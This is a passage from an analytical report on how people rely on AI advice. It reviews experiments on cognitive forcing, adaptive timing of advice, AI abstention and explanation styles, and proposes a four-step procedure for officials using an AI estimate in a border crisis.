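Cognitive forcing clearly made people less likely to accept wrong advice. But people who had no AI system chose the right ingredient for the same meals 49 per cent of the time. Immediate advice had therefore lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing restored only 19 of them. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

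Forcing may also have led people to reject correct advice more often. Over all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent with immediate advice. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. If that fall is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when a system is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. With a system wrong 5 per cent of the time, people would give about 4 fewer correct answers in every 100 if forcing were used. The calculation uses rounded averages, and the 5-point fall could be due to chance, but a ministry should find out how often its system is wrong before it adds a forcing step.

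Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from forcing. Their best evidence is how often people got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI system was wrong. Forcing raised this from 2 to 11 per cent in the high group, which was statistically significant, and from 3 to 6 per cent in the low group, which wasn't. But a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. The gap between the two improvements is about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so it could be due to chance. For the ingredient alone, the improvements were similar, at 21 and 17 points.

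When advice came immediately, people with a high need for cognition also followed wrong suggestions more often than people with a low need, although Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest the opposite. Many in the low group may have been guessing rather than resisting advice. In 38 per cent of cases, its members chose an ingredient that was neither correct nor suggested, compared with 16 per cent in the high group.

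Cognitive forcing was mildly unpopular. Participants found the system more complex with it (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and liking fell significantly only among people with a high need for cognition, whose willingness to make frequent use of the system dropped from 3.75 to 3.44. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who get less enjoyment from thinking might therefore accept stricter forcing steps and benefit from them. Officials who dislike a step may evade it, for example by typing any first answer to see the AI's assessment.

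### Learning when to show advice

If forcing helps people when advice is wrong but hinders them when it is right, a system could change its approach from one decision to the next. In a 2024 study, Buçinca and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to choose among four options: no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

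The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For example, someone who wants to become more flexible should do Pilates rather than run. The program learned from 142 people, who received the different kinds of help more or less at random. It sorted their answers into 64 situations by the person's need for cognition, which of four issues decided the question, whether the AI system was right, how well the person had done on that issue so far, and how much they knew at the start.

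Each answer earned a reward:

*r* = (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*

Here *p* is 1 if the answer was right, *d* is 1 if the person later answered a similar question correctly without help, and *λ* sets how much learning counts. To maximise accuracy, the researchers set *λ* to 0 and ignored future rewards. The program then only had to find the kind of help with which people had most often answered correctly in each situation. It had about 3,400 answers for 256 combinations of situation and help, or about 13 for each, so many of its choices must have been uncertain.

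The program still did well with new people. In experiments with 316 and 964 participants, those it helped were more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation. In the second experiment, they also did better than people who saw only explanations and people who got help at random. Participants with a high need for cognition got 75 per cent right in the first experiment, compared with 71 per cent for the AI system. In the second, those with a low need for cognition got 77 per cent right, compared with the system's 73 per cent.

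But the researchers had given the program information about whether the AI system was right. The program learned mostly to show recommendations when they were right and hide them when they were wrong, so people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but got no help recognising errors. A real system can't have this information. If it did, it could correct its answer. The results therefore show the most that good timing might achieve.

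The study gives little reason to adapt advice to cognitive style when the aim is accuracy. The best choices did not differ significantly between people with a high and a low need for cognition. Every participant also got the version designed for their own group, so the experiments can't show whether a version that ignored style would have done as well. Style mattered more when the aim was to teach people, but the benefit for people with a low need for cognition appeared in the first experiment and not in the second.

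When people had to click a button to see advice, those with a high need for cognition clicked 52 per cent of the time and the others 21 per cent. An optional check may therefore mostly reach people already inclined to check. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also made more mistakes when the AI system was wrong. Some may have thought about a misleading explanation and believed it.

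### Systems that sometimes give no advice

A system that can't detect its own errors can still withhold advice when its confidence is low. How much this helps depends on how well low confidence predicts mistakes. In the earlier example, a trusting official follows 90 per cent of the answers from a system that gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Suppose she would get 65 per cent right on her own.

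| What the system withholds | Questions the official gets right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74 |
| Exactly the 20 wrong answers | 85 |
| 12 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones | About 77 |
| 28 answers at random | About 71 |

An imperfect uncertainty check still helps her a little, but a useless one leaves her worse off than a system that always answers.

Withholding some advice may also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice on every decision. The other group used a system that sometimes abstained. They were told in advance that it would advise selectively, but the abstentions were random. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether their decisions were right.

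When the system sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of its advice, while those who didn't tended to accept less. The self-rated experts also grew less willing to accept advice as the experiment went on, and abstention slowed this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired of repeatedly comparing an adviser's judgement with their own, so a few breaks make them more receptive. The evidence fits this explanation, but the researchers randomly assigned abstention, not tiredness, so something else could have both reduced tiredness and increased acceptance.

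The advice in the experiment was always sound, so participants could wrongly reject it but could not wrongly accept it. Abstention seems to reduce wrong rejection among people who think they are experts and may increase it among people who don't. An overconfident official might also accept more bad advice if she believes the system gives advice only when its confidence is high. Perceived expertise isn't a cognitive style, so a ministry that wanted to adapt abstention to its officials would need to ask how well they think they know the subject, not how much they enjoy thinking.

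In a crisis, officials may take a blank screen to mean that nothing is wrong, which would be an error of omission. When the system cannot produce an estimate, it should therefore display "no estimate" and the reason, such as a lack of recent images.

### Explanations for different people

Designers could also give each official the kind of explanation that suits her. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six kinds in written scenarios about AI decisions, such as refusing a bank loan. A complete explanation lists every factor. Others compare the applicant with someone who got the loan, compare her circumstances with her earlier ones, or describe what would have happened if her income had been higher. In the border crisis, an explanation of the last kind could be: "If the fuel trucks had stayed in their depot, the estimated chance of an exercise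 would be 85 per cent, not 70."

Ahn and colleagues found that the value of explanations based on such contrasts depended on the person, the kind of decision and the effort the explanation required, which fits the older idea that the task matters as well as the user. People did not generally prefer these explanations or understand them best, although many researchers had expected people to find them the most natural.

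The participants were members of the public who rated explanations of decisions that an AI system had already made. They did not have to accept or reject advice, so their ratings can't show whether a well-chosen explanation makes people less likely to accept bad advice or reject good advice. An explanation that someone likes could easily make both errors more likely. An official who prefers short explanations might never learn that the images are old, and one who prefers long explanations might find something to object to in every one.

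A simpler solution is to let officials choose how much detail they see, while the interface always shows the few facts that nobody should miss. Ahn and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on wrong advice when they helped choose what an explanation covered. Officials can also change their settings when the task changes, which is easier than taking a new personality test.

### A procedure for the crisis room

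Everyone follows the same four-step procedure below, because officials who dislike checking would probably skip optional steps. Each official records a first judgement, sees the AI system's advice and tested error rates, and writes down a reason for following or overriding the advice. A second person then argues against the conclusion. The times are assumptions for a crisis cell that has an hour to decide.

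| Step | Closest evidence | People studied | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record a first judgement** | Direct: one of three forcing steps that together reduced wrong acceptance | Online workers | 4 minutes |
| **Show tested error rates** | Partial: a description of the adviser's testing affected cadets but not young civilians | West Point cadets and members of the public | 1 minute |
| **Give a reason** | Indirect: checklists and pauses before diagnosis | Clinicians | 5 minutes |
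| **Argue the opposite** | Indirect: historical comparisons of advisory systems | American presidents | 10 minutes |

In the first step, each official privately writes down the chance of an attack and how bad each possible mistake would be. The official who likes to check evidence might write 40 per cent, and her colleague who has long expected an attack might write 75. They do this before seeing the AI system's figure or hearing the most senior person's opinion, so neither can influence their estimates. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

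This step could backfire with officials who have a high need for closure, because they may stick to whatever they write. Also asking them to name one fact that would change their minds might help. An avoidant official may write "50 per cent" rather than commit himself, but the minister would at least learn that the official has no view.

The AI system then displays its estimate, a 30 per cent chance of an attack, and how often attacks followed similar estimates in testing. Suppose they followed 28 of 80. That is 35 per cent, slightly above the estimate, but with only 80 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 45 per cent. This test record is different from the system's own confidence. In the 2021 experiment, showing people the AI system's confidence made no significant difference to their accuracy when they already had an explanation. But if every test used fresh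 images, the record is a poor guide to an estimate in which half the images are two days old.

In the third step, officials must give a reason for following the estimate or for overriding it. If only overriding required one, an avoidant official could follow the system to save himself trouble and blame. Good reasons for overriding include information that the system lacks and faults in its data. The official can point to the old images and ask for another satellite pass. Her colleague cites the fuel trucks, but the estimate already accounts for them, so he would be counting them twice.

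Officials should also record when they accept the estimate but disagree about the harm. Even if both accepted the 35 per cent estimate, the defence adviser and the diplomat described earlier would make opposite recommendations, and the minister could see why from their written reasons. Having to write down reasons won't stop a clever official from defending a bad judgement well, and may even encourage it, but colleagues can at least reject reasons that merely repeat the advice.

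If the cell now leans towards waiting, one member spends ten minutes preparing and presenting the case for putting the army on alert. As in George's multiple advocacy, she needs the resources to argue properly, including access to the original images. If she asks the same AI system for counterarguments, they may depend on the same outdated images. She may also argue half-heartedly if she doesn't believe the case. The exercise can still be useful if the cell asks her for the quickest check that might prove the majority wrong, such as telephoning the defence attaché to ask whether the neighbour's spring exercises have begun.

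A ministry could test the procedure in exercises by having some cells skip one randomly chosen step. The AI system should give correct advice in some exercises and wrong advice in others, so that nobody mistakes general suspicion for skill at catching errors. The ministry could also record the officials' need for cognition and need for closure to see whether any step helps some of them and hinders others.

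The four steps would take 20 minutes of the hour. Suppose they reduced wrong decisions from 26 to 20 in every 100. They would prevent 6 wrong decisions but delay all 100, so they would be worth using if a 20-minute delay did less than 6 per cent as much harm as a wrong decision. It is plausible that a delay would do so little harm when brigades need hours to reach the border, but the captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes. For decisions that fast, the designers would have to put the error rates on the display beforehand, and the crew might have time for only one check, such as a second person reading the aircraft's altitude aloud from the console.
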